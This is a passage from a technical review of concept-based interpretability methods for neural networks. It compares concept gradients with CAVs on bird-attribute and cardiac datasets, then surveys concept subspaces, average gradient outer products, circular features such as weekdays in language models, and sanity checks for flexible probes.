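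The evidence for the stopping rule differs between the two versions. In the preprint, the best scores on bird pictures generally occurred where concept accuracy levelled off. The published version reports that unfreezing more layers can improve concept prediction but worsen explanations, and that the best results came close to the end of the network. For ResNet-50, the concept model was 79.3 per cent accurate with only the last block and the final layer unfrozen. Unfreezing one more block raised accuracy only to 79.4 per cent and made the explanations slightly worse, so the rule would have picked the right layer in this case.

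### A test with known answers

Only the preprint reports a test in which the correct concept gradients are known. Bai and colleagues drew two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65, defined the concepts c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀) and c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁), and set the target to y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁, so the correct gradients are 0.3633 and 0.2271 for every input. They trained a network with four hidden layers to predict y, two more networks to predict the concepts, and CAVs at the first three hidden layers. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for concept gradients and 0.0347 for the best CAV, or typical errors of about 0.06 and 0.19.

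In this example, a linear classifier could separate high from low concept values perfectly in the raw input, although Bai and colleagues present it as a simple case in which linear separability fails. A sine rises until its argument reaches π/2, about 1.57, and the largest argument here is 0.9198 × 1.65 = 1.52. Both concepts therefore rise over the whole range, and any threshold on c₁ is also a threshold on x₁.

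The slope does vary. One unit of x₁ adds 0.92 units of the second concept in the middle of the range but only about 0.05 at the edges. A linear concept model has the same slope everywhere, so it gets the size of the step wrong. The example therefore supports using concept gradients for graded concepts with uneven scales, a separate benefit from drawing a curved boundary.

Some of the CAV's error also comes from its units. Bai and colleagues compared the correct answers with the conceptual sensitivity, which uses a vector of length one. In the raw input, a unit vector along x₀ has exactly the right direction, and the slope at the centre of the range is not the problem, but the sensitivity there is 0.3633 × 0.5388 = 0.196. The CAVs came from hidden layers, where the scale would be different but just as arbitrary. A linear concept model with the squared-length divisor would have separated the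 effect of the units from that of the varying slope.

### Ranking the attributes of birds

The main test uses the CUB bird pictures and the 112 visual attributes that Crabbé and van der Schaar also used. For each picture, Bai and colleagues ranked the attributes by their concept gradients and computed recall@30, the fraction of the attributes labelled as present that appeared in the top 30. A random ranking would score 30/112, or about .27, on average.

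The published version scores each picture and each class separately. Both versions compare the best layer for each method.

| Network | Preprint: CAV | Preprint: CG | Published, per picture: CAV | Published, per picture: CG | Published, per class: CAV | Published, per class: CG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | .73 | .98 | .56 | .61 | .62 | .79 |
| ResNet-50 | .61 | .98 | .56 | .63 | .59 | .83 |
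| VGG16 | .72 | .98 | .53 | .64 | .63 | .87 |

Concept gradients win in every comparison, but the size of the lead depends on the version. The preprint's introduction gives yet another figure, a best recall@30 that is 6 per cent higher than CAV's best, while the table shows a lead of about 25 points on Inception-v3 and VGG16 and 36 on ResNet-50. No pair of figures in the table gives 6, so that figure may come from an earlier round of experiments. The published version gives leads of 7.9 per cent for pictures and 21.7 per cent for classes. These are the better figures to cite because they match the differences in points in its tables, averaged over the three networks.

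The formula in the published version also mistakenly divides the number of correct attributes by k, the length of the list. With 30 to 40 attributes present in a picture, this formula could not give a score above .80 at k = 50, but the table reports scores up to .96. The scores must come from dividing by the number of attributes present, as in the usual definition of recall.

The drop from .98 to about .63 per picture probably comes from the labels. In the preprint, every picture of a species has the same attributes, which Bai and colleagues set by majority vote because the crowdworkers often disagreed. The published version takes a majority vote only to get the class-level answer, which suggests that its per-picture labels are the individual annotations, although its appendix still describes the old procedure. The accuracy of the concept models fits this explanation, since the one in an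 ablation carried over from the preprint is 97 per cent accurate, while those in the new tables reach 79 per cent.

The benchmark has one list of attributes per species, so a method can do well on it without measuring importance. Like the region classifiers, a concept model that starts as a species classifier can predict "yellow wings" from the species alone. Its gradient then points towards the activations of yellow-winged species. For a yellow-winged bird, this direction probably overlaps with the one that raises the output for its own species, so the concept gradient is positive whether or not that output responds to wing colour. Ranking concepts by their gradients then recovers the list of attributes from the training labels.

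In the published tables, the concept models reach 79 per cent accuracy and the linear CAVs reach between 70 and 73. Bai and colleagues describe a search over learning rates, schedules and weight penalties for the concept models but no comparable search for the CAVs. Part of the gap may come from tuning, as with the region classifiers for the same birds.

More complex concept models didn't help. Bai and colleagues duplicated the last blocks of ResNet-50 up to four times, and concept accuracy stayed between 79.1 and 79.5 per cent. They conclude that recall didn't improve either. Recall per picture fell slightly, but recall per class rose from .83 to .86 with four copies of the final block. Averaging the concept gradient over eight slightly noisy copies of each activation made no consistent difference.

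### Why the joint version does worst

The joint pseudo-inverse is the general form of the method, but it scores far lower on this benchmark than treating each concept separately. In the preprint, its recall@30 on Inception-v3 was .31, barely above a random ranking, compared with .98 for separate treatment. In the published version, it was .35 compared with .61 per image, and .41 compared with .78 per class.

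One reason is that the benchmark counts every attribute that is present as important, although an attribute can be present without being important. Bird attributes also overlap heavily. A black bird may have black wings, a black back and a black breast, and these attributes probably have similar gradients. Treating the attributes separately gives all of them high scores. Treating them jointly measures the effect of making the wings blacker while the back and breast stay the same colour, so it may give one attribute most of the credit and the others scores that are near zero or negative. The benchmark then counts the low-scoring attributes as misses, even if their scores describe the network correctly.

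Noise is the other likely reason. With 112 concepts, many of them similar, the joint calculation magnifies small errors in the gradients, as the example with −9 and 10 suggests. A user could check which explanation is right by training several concept models with different random seeds. The joint scores should stay roughly the same across seeds if they reflect the network, but change if they come from noise.

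Ridge regression offers a compromise by adding a penalty on large scores to the least-squares problem. With no penalty it returns the joint scores, and with a very large one it ranks the concepts by the plain dot product ∇c · ∇l. Bai and colleagues tested only these two extremes, so it's unknown whether a moderate penalty would keep the benefit of holding other concepts fixed without the instability.

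The choice of divisor, which is the main difference between the formula and conceptual sensitivity, also barely affects the benchmark results. On Inception-v3, Bai and colleagues compared dividing by the squared length of the concept's gradient with dividing by its length, dividing by the lengths of both gradients, and not dividing at all. Per-picture recall@30 was between .60 and .61 for all four. They take this as a sign that trained networks rarely have the extreme scales of their constructed example.

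All four schemes in that comparison must give the same class results (.783), because the class score counts only signs and a positive divisor doesn't change a score's sign. Two of the four per-picture results must also agree, because dividing by the length of the output's gradient scales every concept's score equally within a picture. The three remaining rankings per picture are similar, which is reasonable evidence that the divisor rarely changes which concepts rank highest. The experiment can't show whether the scores are accurate as changes per unit of the concept.

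### How much the result depends on the concept model

Two concept models can both predict a concept well and still explain the same network differently. Bai and colleagues tested this by computing the gradients at the input pixels, the only representation that networks of different types share. The recall@30 figures below are the same in both versions, so they belong with the preprint's .98 rather than with the later results.

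| Network to explain | Concept model: Inception-v3 | Concept model: ResNet-50 | Concept model: VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | .87 | .54 | .49 |
| ResNet-50 | .62 | .93 | .55 |
| VGG16 | .53 | .61 | .95 |

Explanations were much better when the concept model had the same architecture as the network being explained. They were also better when it started from that network's weights. For Inception-v3, a concept model that started from the network's own weights had a recall@30 of .87 and was 97 per cent accurate, while one that started from general ImageNet weights had a recall@30 of .58 and was 92 per cent accurate. Because the two models also differed in how accurately they predicted the concepts, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the starting weights from that of accuracy.

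These results support the advice to fine-tune a copy of the network. They also suggest that the concept gradient depends on the choice of concept model, as well as on the network and the concept. A score near zero may mean that the output doesn't depend on the concept, or that the concept model used different evidence for the concept than the network did, as in the example with two copies of red. Comparing concept models trained with different seeds would show how much a score depends on the choice of model, though it can't rule out a bias they all share.

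### Heart attack patients

Bai and colleagues also applied the method to medical records. The data cover 1,700 patients who went to hospital with a heart attack, with 112 measurements and items of medical history for each. One network predicts from these whether the patient dies, and concept models predict 11 complications from the same inputs. The researchers averaged the concept gradients over patients and compared the result with statements in the medical literature about how dangerous each complication is. The published version adds CAV scores, averaged in the same way. Six of the eleven complications are:

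| Complication | Concept gradient | CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Another heart attack | 3.47 | 2.55 |
| Chronic heart failure | 3.27 | −1.26 |
| Rupture of the heart muscle | 1.62 | 6.52 |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 0.91 | 1.90 |
| Dressler syndrome | 0.32 | −2.85 |
| Angina after the heart attack | −1.40 | −2.85 |

Bai and colleagues find that both methods largely agree with the literature and that the CAV deviates in a few cases, such as chronic heart failure. Their sources put the yearly mortality of severe heart failure at about 40 per cent, so the CAV's negative score looks medically wrong. But they also quote a description of rupture of the heart muscle as "usually fatal", and the CAV ranks it first of the eleven, while the concept gradient ranks it fourth. Neither method can be scored against a firm ranking, because the literature is presented as quotations rather than comparable mortality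 rates.

The comparison tests both whether the network has learned sound medicine and whether the explanation describes the network correctly. A faithful explanation of a bad network would disagree with the literature. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the inputs date from the patient's admission or earlier, so the concept models predict the risk of a complication. A factor such as old age could raise both that risk and the risk of death, which would make the concept gradient positive even for a harmless complication.

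The sizes of the scores are also uncertain. The complications are yes-or-no labels, so each score's units depend on how steep its concept model is, and Bai and colleagues do not report these models' accuracy. With 1,700 patients, there are few positive examples of a rare complication such as a rupture. Bai and colleagues warn that a nonlinear concept model needs enough data to avoid overfitting, and that the quality of the explanation depends heavily on how well the model captures the concept.

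### What the method asks of the user

The method requires gradients, so a user needs access to the network's weights, and also has to supply the concepts in advance. Training is the larger burden, because the procedure above trains part of a network once for every layer it tries, while fitting a CAV takes a few hundred activations and a linear classifier. Scoring a picture is also slower. For CAVs, one gradient of the class output serves all the concepts, but each nonlinear concept needs its own gradient, so 112 attributes require 112 more gradients for every picture.

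Two pictures of the same species can have quite different concept directions, which makes the result harder to interpret, and the class score hides this variation because it is only the share of positive signs. However, "the output rises by 0.4 for each extra unit of the concept" is easier to understand than a directional derivative, provided that the unit means something to the reader.

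## Representing a concept by several directions or a subspace

Unlike a concept gradient, a concept subspace is the same for every picture, so the user has a fixed object to inspect.

### Projections and projected gradients

Suppose a layer holds D numbers and the user has d directions, u₁ to u_d, each of length one and all perpendicular to one another. These directions form an orthonormal basis of the concept subspace. With the directions as the columns of a matrix U, the concept coordinates of an activation h are

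Uᵀh = (u₁ · h, u₂ · h, …, u_d · h).

Multiplying the coordinates by U gives UUᵀh, a point in the layer's activation space. It is the projection of h onto the subspace, the point there closest to h. The remainder, h − UUᵀh, is perpendicular to every direction in the subspace.

The projected class gradient, Uᵀ∇lₖ(h), lists how fast the output for class k changes along each basis direction of the subspace. If the gradient is (3, 4, 12) and the subspace spans the first two coordinates of the layer, the projected gradient is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the output changes at a rate of at most 5 along any direction in the subspace, compared with at most 13 in the whole layer.

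A length has no sign. It shows how strongly the class output depends on the subspace, but not whether the concept raises or lowers it, so the TCAV score doesn't carry over. A signed alternative multiplies each concept coordinate by the sensitivity along it and adds up the products:

R = (Uᵀh) · (Uᵀ∇lₖ(h)).

R is the relevance of the subspace. It approximates how much the output would fall if the activation lost its projection on the subspace.

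### When one direction is enough

In the four-animal layout, tigers lie at √2 along the direction u = (1, 1)/√2, zebras at −√2, and lions and cows at 0. The rule |u · h| > 0.7 therefore picks out the striped animals without error. A linear probe can't express this rule because it has only one threshold. So a concept may need only one direction even if it isn't linearly separable.

The usual methods don't find this direction. The difference of means is the zero vector, and a linear probe does no better. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a set of points varies most. It also fails when applied to all four animals together, because they vary equally in every direction, but it finds the direction when applied to the striped animals alone.

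Relevance also solves a problem with signs. With the earlier tiger output h₁ + h₂ and zebra output −h₁ − h₂, the sensitivities along u are +√2 and −√2, but the relevance is √2 × √2 = 2 for a tiger and (−√2) × (−√2) = 2 for a zebra. However, relevance depends on the origin of the layer's activation space. If every activation moved by (3, 3) and the next layer subtracted that shift, the network's outputs would stay the same, but the zebra's relevance would become −4. Subtracting the average activation before computing relevance avoids this.

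With several directions, the length of the projection, |Uᵀh|, replaces |u · h|. A threshold on this length already gives a curved boundary, such as a cylinder for a two-dimensional subspace of a three-dimensional layer.

Subspaces are therefore close relatives of the regions that kernel classifiers draw. A support vector classifier with the kernel (h · h′)² learns a weighted sum of squared coordinates. On the four animals it learns a multiple of

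h₁h₂ = ½ [(u · h)² − (v · h)²], with v = (1, −1)/√2,

so length along u counts for stripes and length along v counts against them. An RBF region differs in that it depends on distances in the whole layer and not only on a few directions. The rule |u · h| > 0.7 also classifies the point (4, 4) as clearly striped, although it is far from every animal.

### Clustering activations into subspaces

Some methods don't need a concept set. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, look for subspaces in the activations themselves and name them afterwards:

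1. Take the last layer before the network's final linear step, and record the activation at each position of the image grid for a set of pictures.
2. Write each of these vectors as a combination of as few of the others as possible. Vectors in the same subspace can be built from one another, so a clustering algorithm can group them by these combinations. This is sparse subspace clustering.
3. Apply PCA to each cluster, and keep as many components as an estimate of the cluster's dimension suggests. These components are the basis of one concept subspace.
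4. Look at the image regions with the longest projections on each subspace to work out what the concept is.

The subspaces need not be perpendicular. If they don't overlap, every activation splits into exactly one part per concept plus a part outside all of them. At this layer the class output is w · h + b, where w is the class's weight vector, so the dot products of w with the parts add up to the output minus b. For a picture of a police van, the researchers interpreted the concepts as roughly windows, livery, blue lights, a building and tyres.

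They also measure how much of w the concepts cover. Let w⊥ be the part of w that is perpendicular to all the concept subspaces. The completeness score is

η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|².

If w = (3, 0, 4) and the concepts together span the first two coordinates, then the part of w orthogonal to that span is w⊥ = (0, 0, 4), and the share of w's squared length inside the span is η = 1 − 16/25 = 0.36.

Vielhaben and colleagues compared methods of finding concepts for ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50 with 2,048 channels. They counted how many concepts each method needed to reach η = .5. The last column multiplies the two averages to give a rough total.

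| Method | Average dimensions per concept | Average number of concepts | Approximate total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse subspace clustering | 44.2 | 4.8 | 212 |
| k-means clustering | 74.7 | 2.7 | 202 |
| PCA, one direction per concept | 1 | 146.7 | 147 |

Vielhaben and colleagues stress that single directions require 30 times as many concepts as subspaces. This is a real advantage for subspaces, since an explanation with 147 concepts is hard to read. But single directions need fewer dimensions in total, so subspaces help by grouping the directions, not by describing the class more compactly. The grouping is useful only if people can make sense of each group of 44 directions.

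As a baseline for the completeness score, a random subspace of 212 dimensions would cover on average 212/2,048 of w, or about .10, so the clusters do capture directions that matter to the class. However, the single direction w scores exactly 1, and "looks like this class" is not a helpful concept. A high score therefore shows that the concepts cover what the class output depends on, but is little evidence that they are good concepts.

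The researchers also tested requiring the subspaces to be perpendicular. They covered the image regions of each concept in order of relevance, inpainted the gaps, and measured how fast accuracy fell. With perpendicular subspaces, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept, so the method had found only one that mattered. In a picture of a golden retriever, only the unrestricted version separated the head from the fur. This makes sense if heads and fur produce similar activations, because whichever subspace comes first then takes the shared part.

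A fast fall in accuracy isn't enough to judge a method by, since a single "concept" covering the whole dog would produce the fastest fall. Vielhaben and colleagues point this out and also judge the methods by looking at the concepts.

Unrestricted subspaces share a problem with joint concept gradients: similar concepts can receive large relevances of opposite sign that nearly cancel.

### Directions that the class output depends on

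PCA selects directions in which the activations vary, even if the network ignores that variation. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, instead choose the directions with the highest average relevance. They write the relevance as

R = (Uᵀh) · (Uᵀc),

where c describes how the output responds to each number in the layer. For the simplest attribution method, gradient times input, c is the class gradient. The best d directions are the eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues of the matrix

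Σ = average of (hcᵀ + chᵀ).

Suppose half of the activations are (3, 1) and the other half are (−3, 1), and the output equals the second number, so c = (0, 1). PCA without centring gives (1, 0), because the average squares of the two numbers are 9 and 1. The only nonzero entry in Σ is a 2 in the lower right corner, so the most relevant direction is (0, 1). Chormai and colleagues call the method based on Σ principal relevant component analysis (PRCA).

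They tested it on 50 ImageNet classes, with 10,000 activation vectors per class. For each class they kept a single direction, computed a heat map from the relevance of that direction alone, and removed patches of the image from most to least relevant. A lower score means that the class output fell faster, so the heat map had found the important patches. These are the scores for two networks with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer:

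| Part of the layer kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 5.97 | 3.75 |
| Random direction | 9.28 | 5.46 |
| Most relevant channel | 7.67 | 4.55 |
| PCA direction | 7.92 | 6.64 |
| PRCA direction | 5.36 | 3.84 |

Heat maps from one direction per class roughly matched those from the whole layer. They were better in two of the six combinations of network and attribution method tested and slightly worse in the other four. But each direction summarises the evidence for a class, and that evidence usually mixes several concepts.

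To separate them, Chormai and colleagues divide the layer into several perpendicular subspaces. Their objective favors subspaces that are very relevant for some images, and balances relevance across subspaces so that no single one dominates. For "basketball", four subspaces in VGG16 correspond to the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. In a version of the patch test that removes the top patches for all four subspaces together, the score was 5.97 without a split and 2.81 with it. A random split into four scored 4.07, so more than half of the improvement came from splitting and the rest from choosing the subspaces.

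The method can expose unwanted shortcuts. VGG16 recognises cartons partly by the Chinese characters of a watermark that appears on many training images. One of the four subspaces for "carton" identified watermarked images with an AUROC of .909, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then added watermarks to a quarter of the images of other classes. Subtracting this subspace's above-average relevance from the carton output raised accuracy by 3.6 points. They subtracted only the excess because the subspace also contained some evidence unrelated to the watermark. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy by 4.8 points but required examples with artificial watermarks.

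These perpendicular subspaces seem to conflict with the golden retriever result, but the two experiments used different layers and methods. Chormai and colleagues optimised all the subspaces together in the middle of VGG16, while Vielhaben and colleagues, in the perpendicular version of their method, fixed them one after another in the last layer.

### A distribution over resampled concept vectors

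A CAV changes with the examples used to train it. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, use this variation to represent a concept as a distribution of vectors, which they call a Gaussian concept subspace. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that don't. They drew 1,000 of each, trained a logistic regression on a language model's activations for them, and repeated this 1,000 times. They computed the mean and variance of each coordinate across the 1,000 weight vectors, and sampled new concept vectors within one standard deviation of the mean.

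The trained vectors had cosine similarities of about .8 to .9 with one another, and the sampled vectors had similarities above .93. Most of this increase follows from the sampling, although the researchers interpret it as greater consistency. Truncating a normal distribution at one standard deviation on either side of the mean reduces its variance to 29 per cent. If every coordinate is truncated this way, trained vectors with a similarity of .85 produce sampled vectors with a similarity of about .95, whatever the concept.

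The sampled vectors classified descriptions at least as well as the trained ones, but the comparison favours the sampled vectors. Zhao and colleagues tested each trained vector only on descriptions that it hadn't been trained on. They tested the sampled vectors on all 10,000 descriptions, even though the probes averaged to get the mean had together been trained on nearly all of them.

It is also doubtful whether the result is a subspace in the usual sense. The Gaussian varies in every coordinate of the layer, so its samples span the whole layer. The method also treats the coordinates as independent, which discards the correlations that would reveal a subspace. If a concept had three directions, the trained vectors would vary mainly along a few combinations of coordinates, and their full covariance matrix would have a few large eigenvalues. If the vectors differ only because each probe was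 trained on different examples, their spread would shrink with larger training sets, as Wenkmann and Garreau showed for CAVs as the number of random negatives grows.

The steering test supports reading the Gaussian as an uncertain estimate of one direction. Zhao and colleagues steered a model from angry towards joyful film reviews by adding the average of the sampled vectors, which is a single vector close to the Gaussian's mean. The averaged vector's best joyfulness score was 2.98, compared with 3.02 for one linear probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the difference of means, but it gave more fluent text at six of the nine strengths tested. Resampling is a good way to measure a CAV's reliability and average out some of its noise, but it gives little evidence that a concept has several dimensions.

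### Average gradient outer products

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) summarises the varying gradients of a nonlinear concept model in one matrix:

M = average of ∇f(h)∇f(h)ᵀ over the examples,

where f is the model that predicts the concept. For any direction u of length one, uᵀMu is the average squared slope of f along u. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which f is steepest on average. The idea comes from statistics: *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces it to work from 1989.

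If f is linear with weight vector w, then the AGOP M equals wwᵀ, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, and its eigenvector points along the CAV. If f depends on three directions, M has at most three nonzero eigenvalues. Squaring the slopes keeps opposite gradients from canceling, which matters for concepts with two-sided thresholds. On the four animals, the model f(h) = (u · h)² has opposite gradients at tigers and zebras, so its average gradient is zero, but M = 4uuᵀ, which recovers u.

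Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, compute the average gradient outer product (AGOP), a matrix M, with a recursive feature machine. They fit a kernel predictor to the concept labels, compute M from the predictor's gradients, and use M to redefine distance in the kernel so that differences along important directions count for more. They repeat these steps, then keep the top eigenvectors of M in each layer as the concept's directions. Finally, they train a classifier on the activations' coordinates along these directions from all layers.

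The benefit of the nonlinear step is unclear. On a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, the recursive feature machine had an accuracy of 91.6 per cent in its best single layer, compared with 92.0 for linear regression and 92.8 for logistic regression. When Beaglehole and colleagues applied directions from that task to a broader set of texts, the order reversed, with the recursive feature machine at 82.0 per cent, linear regression at 78.6 and logistic regression at 71.0. Logistic regression's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only .24 there, so its threshold may have transferred badly even if its direction transferred well. Combining layers improved most of the methods, including the linear ones.

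The AGOP gives a subspace, but for steering Beaglehole and colleagues use only the top eigenvector in each layer. This one direction could change a text's language or turn it into verse, and they consider this further evidence that models represent many concepts linearly. However, an eigenvector has no preferred sign. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) chooses the sign by the correlation between the coordinates and the labels. On the four animals this correlation is zero for every direction, so the data don't determine which sign means "more striped".

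The top eigenvector may also not be unique. Suppose f is the concept density from the kernel method instead of (u · h)². Its gradients at the lion and the cow are perpendicular to those at the tiger and the zebra and equally long, so M is 0.0137 times the identity matrix. Both eigenvalues are equal, so no direction is better than another, and the user should keep two. Since (u · h)² also sorts the animals perfectly with one direction, the number of directions depends on the fitted model as well as the concept.

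### Concepts that need more than one dimension

To show that a concept needs two dimensions, it isn't enough to find two directions that help to detect it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a stricter criterion. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that meet one of these conditions:

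- The parts are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- The parts are never active together, as with a separate direction for each breed of dog.

Anything else is irreducible, such as points spread evenly around a circle. A point at the far right of the circle must be at middle height, and this kind of dependence remains after any rotation. The four-animal layout is reducible if the animals are equally common, since h₁ and h₂ are then independent. "Striped" depends on both numbers, but the layer stores two separate yes-or-no features and the concept is a combination of them.

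Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two indices to measure how closely they do. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two coordinates over all rotations. Independent quantities have zero mutual information, so a high value is evidence against a split. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a straight line, and a low share is evidence against a split.

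They found candidates with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An irreducible circle should need many similar dictionary directions, so they clustered the directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and tested the result. In GPT-2, the clusters included days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They conclude from interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B that these models use the circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

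If day k of the week lies at the angle k × 360°/7 on a circle, rotating by about 51 degrees moves every day to the next, which adding a fixed vector cannot do. A plane therefore represents a concept whose values form a cycle better than a vector does. Engels and colleagues stress that such features are still linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

### Curves inside a subspace

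Work from 2026 mostly describes such concepts as curves. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) treats a concept as a space of values, each of which the network maps to an activation. If the map is continuous, the activations form a representation manifold. A range of values gives a curve, a cycle gives a loop, and a rectangle gives a sheet. The concept subspace is the smallest subspace that contains the manifold. It can have many more dimensions than the manifold, because even a curve can bend through many dimensions.

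Curved representations can be useful to a network. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) found that a language model represents its count of characters on a one-dimensional curve that "ripples" through a subspace of several dimensions. A straight line would need only one dimension but would place neighbouring counts close together, while giving every count its own dimension would take too many dimensions. The rippling curve is a compromise. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found open curves for ages and letters and a loop for weekdays. The model's output probabilities for these concepts formed matching shapes.

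When a concept's values lie along a curve in activation space, the best direction for reading off a value changes along the curve. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examines how language models represent the mean and spread of a distribution. It found that the probe direction rotated as the mean changed, so a probe needed at least two dimensions. The paper also tested whether the mean and spread have independent subspaces. If they do, adding their separate effects should give the activation for any combination. The predicted activations did not match the real ones, so giving each concept its own subspace can fail when the concepts interact.

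It is less clear whether the points between the observed values mean anything. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations smoothly between the averages for different values changes a model's behaviour. But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the weekday circle behaves more like seven separate points. When they moved an activation around the circle at constant speed in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. The change was smoother in a late layer, which they expected because late layers represent the output.

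Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represent the time of day. Engels and colleagues had suggested this after finding that early hours shift a day towards the previous one and late hours towards the next. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Steering along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while steering by the part of the early-to-late difference that lies outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, too, the activations formed seven clusters and did not fill the gaps between them.

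The evidence that weekdays need a plane is therefore stronger than the evidence that they form a continuous ring. More generally, real inputs may occupy only a small part of a concept subspace, so a step within the subspace can lead to an activation that no input produces.

### Choosing the number of directions

A subspace can be too small or too large. Appapogu and colleagues aim for a representation that is complete, so that all information about the concept can be extracted from it, and exclusive, so that no other information can. Adding directions never makes a subspace less complete, and the whole layer is trivially complete. But larger subspaces are less exclusive because they also capture lighting, background and other concepts.

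Vielhaben and colleagues estimate the dimension of each cluster from the data and add concepts until they reach a chosen completeness. They found that the number of concepts needed also depends on the network. In a ResNet-50 with its original weights, five concepts covered .89 of the class weights. After a newer training procedure, five covered only .49, and even 30 covered less than three did in the original. Chormai and colleagues instead try a range of sizes and plot the score for each.

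The eigenvalues of an AGOP or PCA give a first estimate of how many directions to keep. If they are 9, 7, 0.2 and 0.1, two directions are the natural choice, but values such as 5, 4, 3 and 2.5 have no clear cutoff. PCA eigenvalues also measure only variance, so choosing by them may discard a rare but important aspect of a concept that has little variance.

A more direct test is to plot the held-out accuracy of a probe on the coordinates against d and choose the d where accuracy levels off. The probe must suit the concept. On the four animals, a linear probe stays at 75 per cent however many directions it uses, while a rule using |u · h| needs only one direction. A flexible probe needs more data as d grows. In 44 dimensions, the average size of the clustered subspaces, a quadratic rule has 44 × 45/2 = 990 weights for squares and products alone, far more than the 400 examples in a typical concept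 set. The examples used to choose d should also be separate from those used to measure the final accuracy.

### Axes within a subspace

The basis of a subspace is mostly arbitrary. If Q is any rotation of the d coordinates, the columns of UQ are also orthonormal and span the same subspace. The projection doesn't change, because UQ(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ, but every coordinate can. For example, turning the axes by 45 degrees changes an activation's coordinates from (3, 4) to (4.95, 0.71). Someone who looked only at the second axis would conclude that the picture has a lot of the concept before the turn and very little after it.

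The weekday circle has the same ambiguity. An axis through Monday looks like a "Monday" feature, but a small rotation points it between Monday and Tuesday, although the circle has not changed. Labeling a single axis, for example as "stripe width", therefore requires separate evidence.

PCA, PRCA and the AGOP return particular axes, ordered by variance, relevance or slope. The ordering can be useful, but these methods force the axes to be perpendicular, and the real factors need not be. For example, the directions for stripe width and stripe orientation might lie at 60 degrees to each other in a layer, and then no orthonormal basis could have one axis for each. Small changes to the concept set can also swap or rotate the axes when two eigenvalues are close. If 60 per cent of the striped pictures show zebras, the leading axis may describe zebra stripes, and a different mix of animals could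 produce a different leading axis.

Some quantities don't depend on the basis:

- The length of the projection, |Uᵀh|, measures how much of the activation lies in the subspace.
- The length of the projected gradient, |Uᵀ∇lₖ(h)|, measures the greatest sensitivity inside the subspace.
- The relevance R adds up all the directions, so a rotation changes its terms but not their sum.

Two subspaces can also be compared without choosing axes, which is useful because two fits can find the same subspace but describe it with quite different basis vectors. For orthonormal bases U and V with the same number of columns, the singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles between the subspaces, and they all equal 1 when the subspaces are identical. If a user fits a two-dimensional subspace on each half of the concept set and gets cosines of .99 and .30, one direction is stable and the other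 depends heavily on the examples, so the data support a single direction more firmly than a plane.

A user who needs meaningful axes can fit them to labels. For stripes, the user can measure width and orientation and fit a direction to each inside the subspace. The two directions need not be perpendicular. Each direction is then a CAV for a narrower concept.

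## Checking that the explanation describes the model and not the classifier

In the four-animal layout, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), an RBF probe detects "striped" by checking whether h₁ and h₂ have the same sign. The network doesn't need this calculation to name the animals. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a layer keeps all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

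Linear probes face the objection too, but regions and concept gradients owe their extra accuracy to flexibility, so they need more checking. These are the main checks:

| Check | What the user does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random concept sets | Fits the same classifier to random or shuffled examples | The concept's class score lies within the range of the random ones |
| Untrained network | Fits the same classifier to a copy of the network with random weights | Accuracy hardly drops |
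| Control task | Gives each class a random label and trains the same classifier to predict it | The classifier learns the random labels almost as well as the concept |
| New negatives | Refits the classifier with fresh draws of negatives | Pictures or class scores change sides between fits |
| Intervention | Changes the activation and measures the output | The output changes no more than after a random change of the same size |

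### Random concept sets and untrained networks

Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for accuracy, but a class score needs its own baseline. If the pictures of crows form a tight cluster, a region fitted to two random groups of pictures may contain the whole cluster or none of it, so the TCAR score for crows can be close to 0 or 1 by chance. If 6 of 20 random regions score above 0.9 for crows, a score of 0.95 for "yellow wings" is weak evidence that the model associates crows with that concept.

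The user should reset the kernel width for the untrained copy, because its activations will have a different scale. A concept model should have the same number of unfrozen layers in both networks, since those layers act as part of the probe. The size of the training set also matters, because a flexible probe may do well on both networks when it has many examples. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which small training sets worked well for distinguishing trained representations from random ones.

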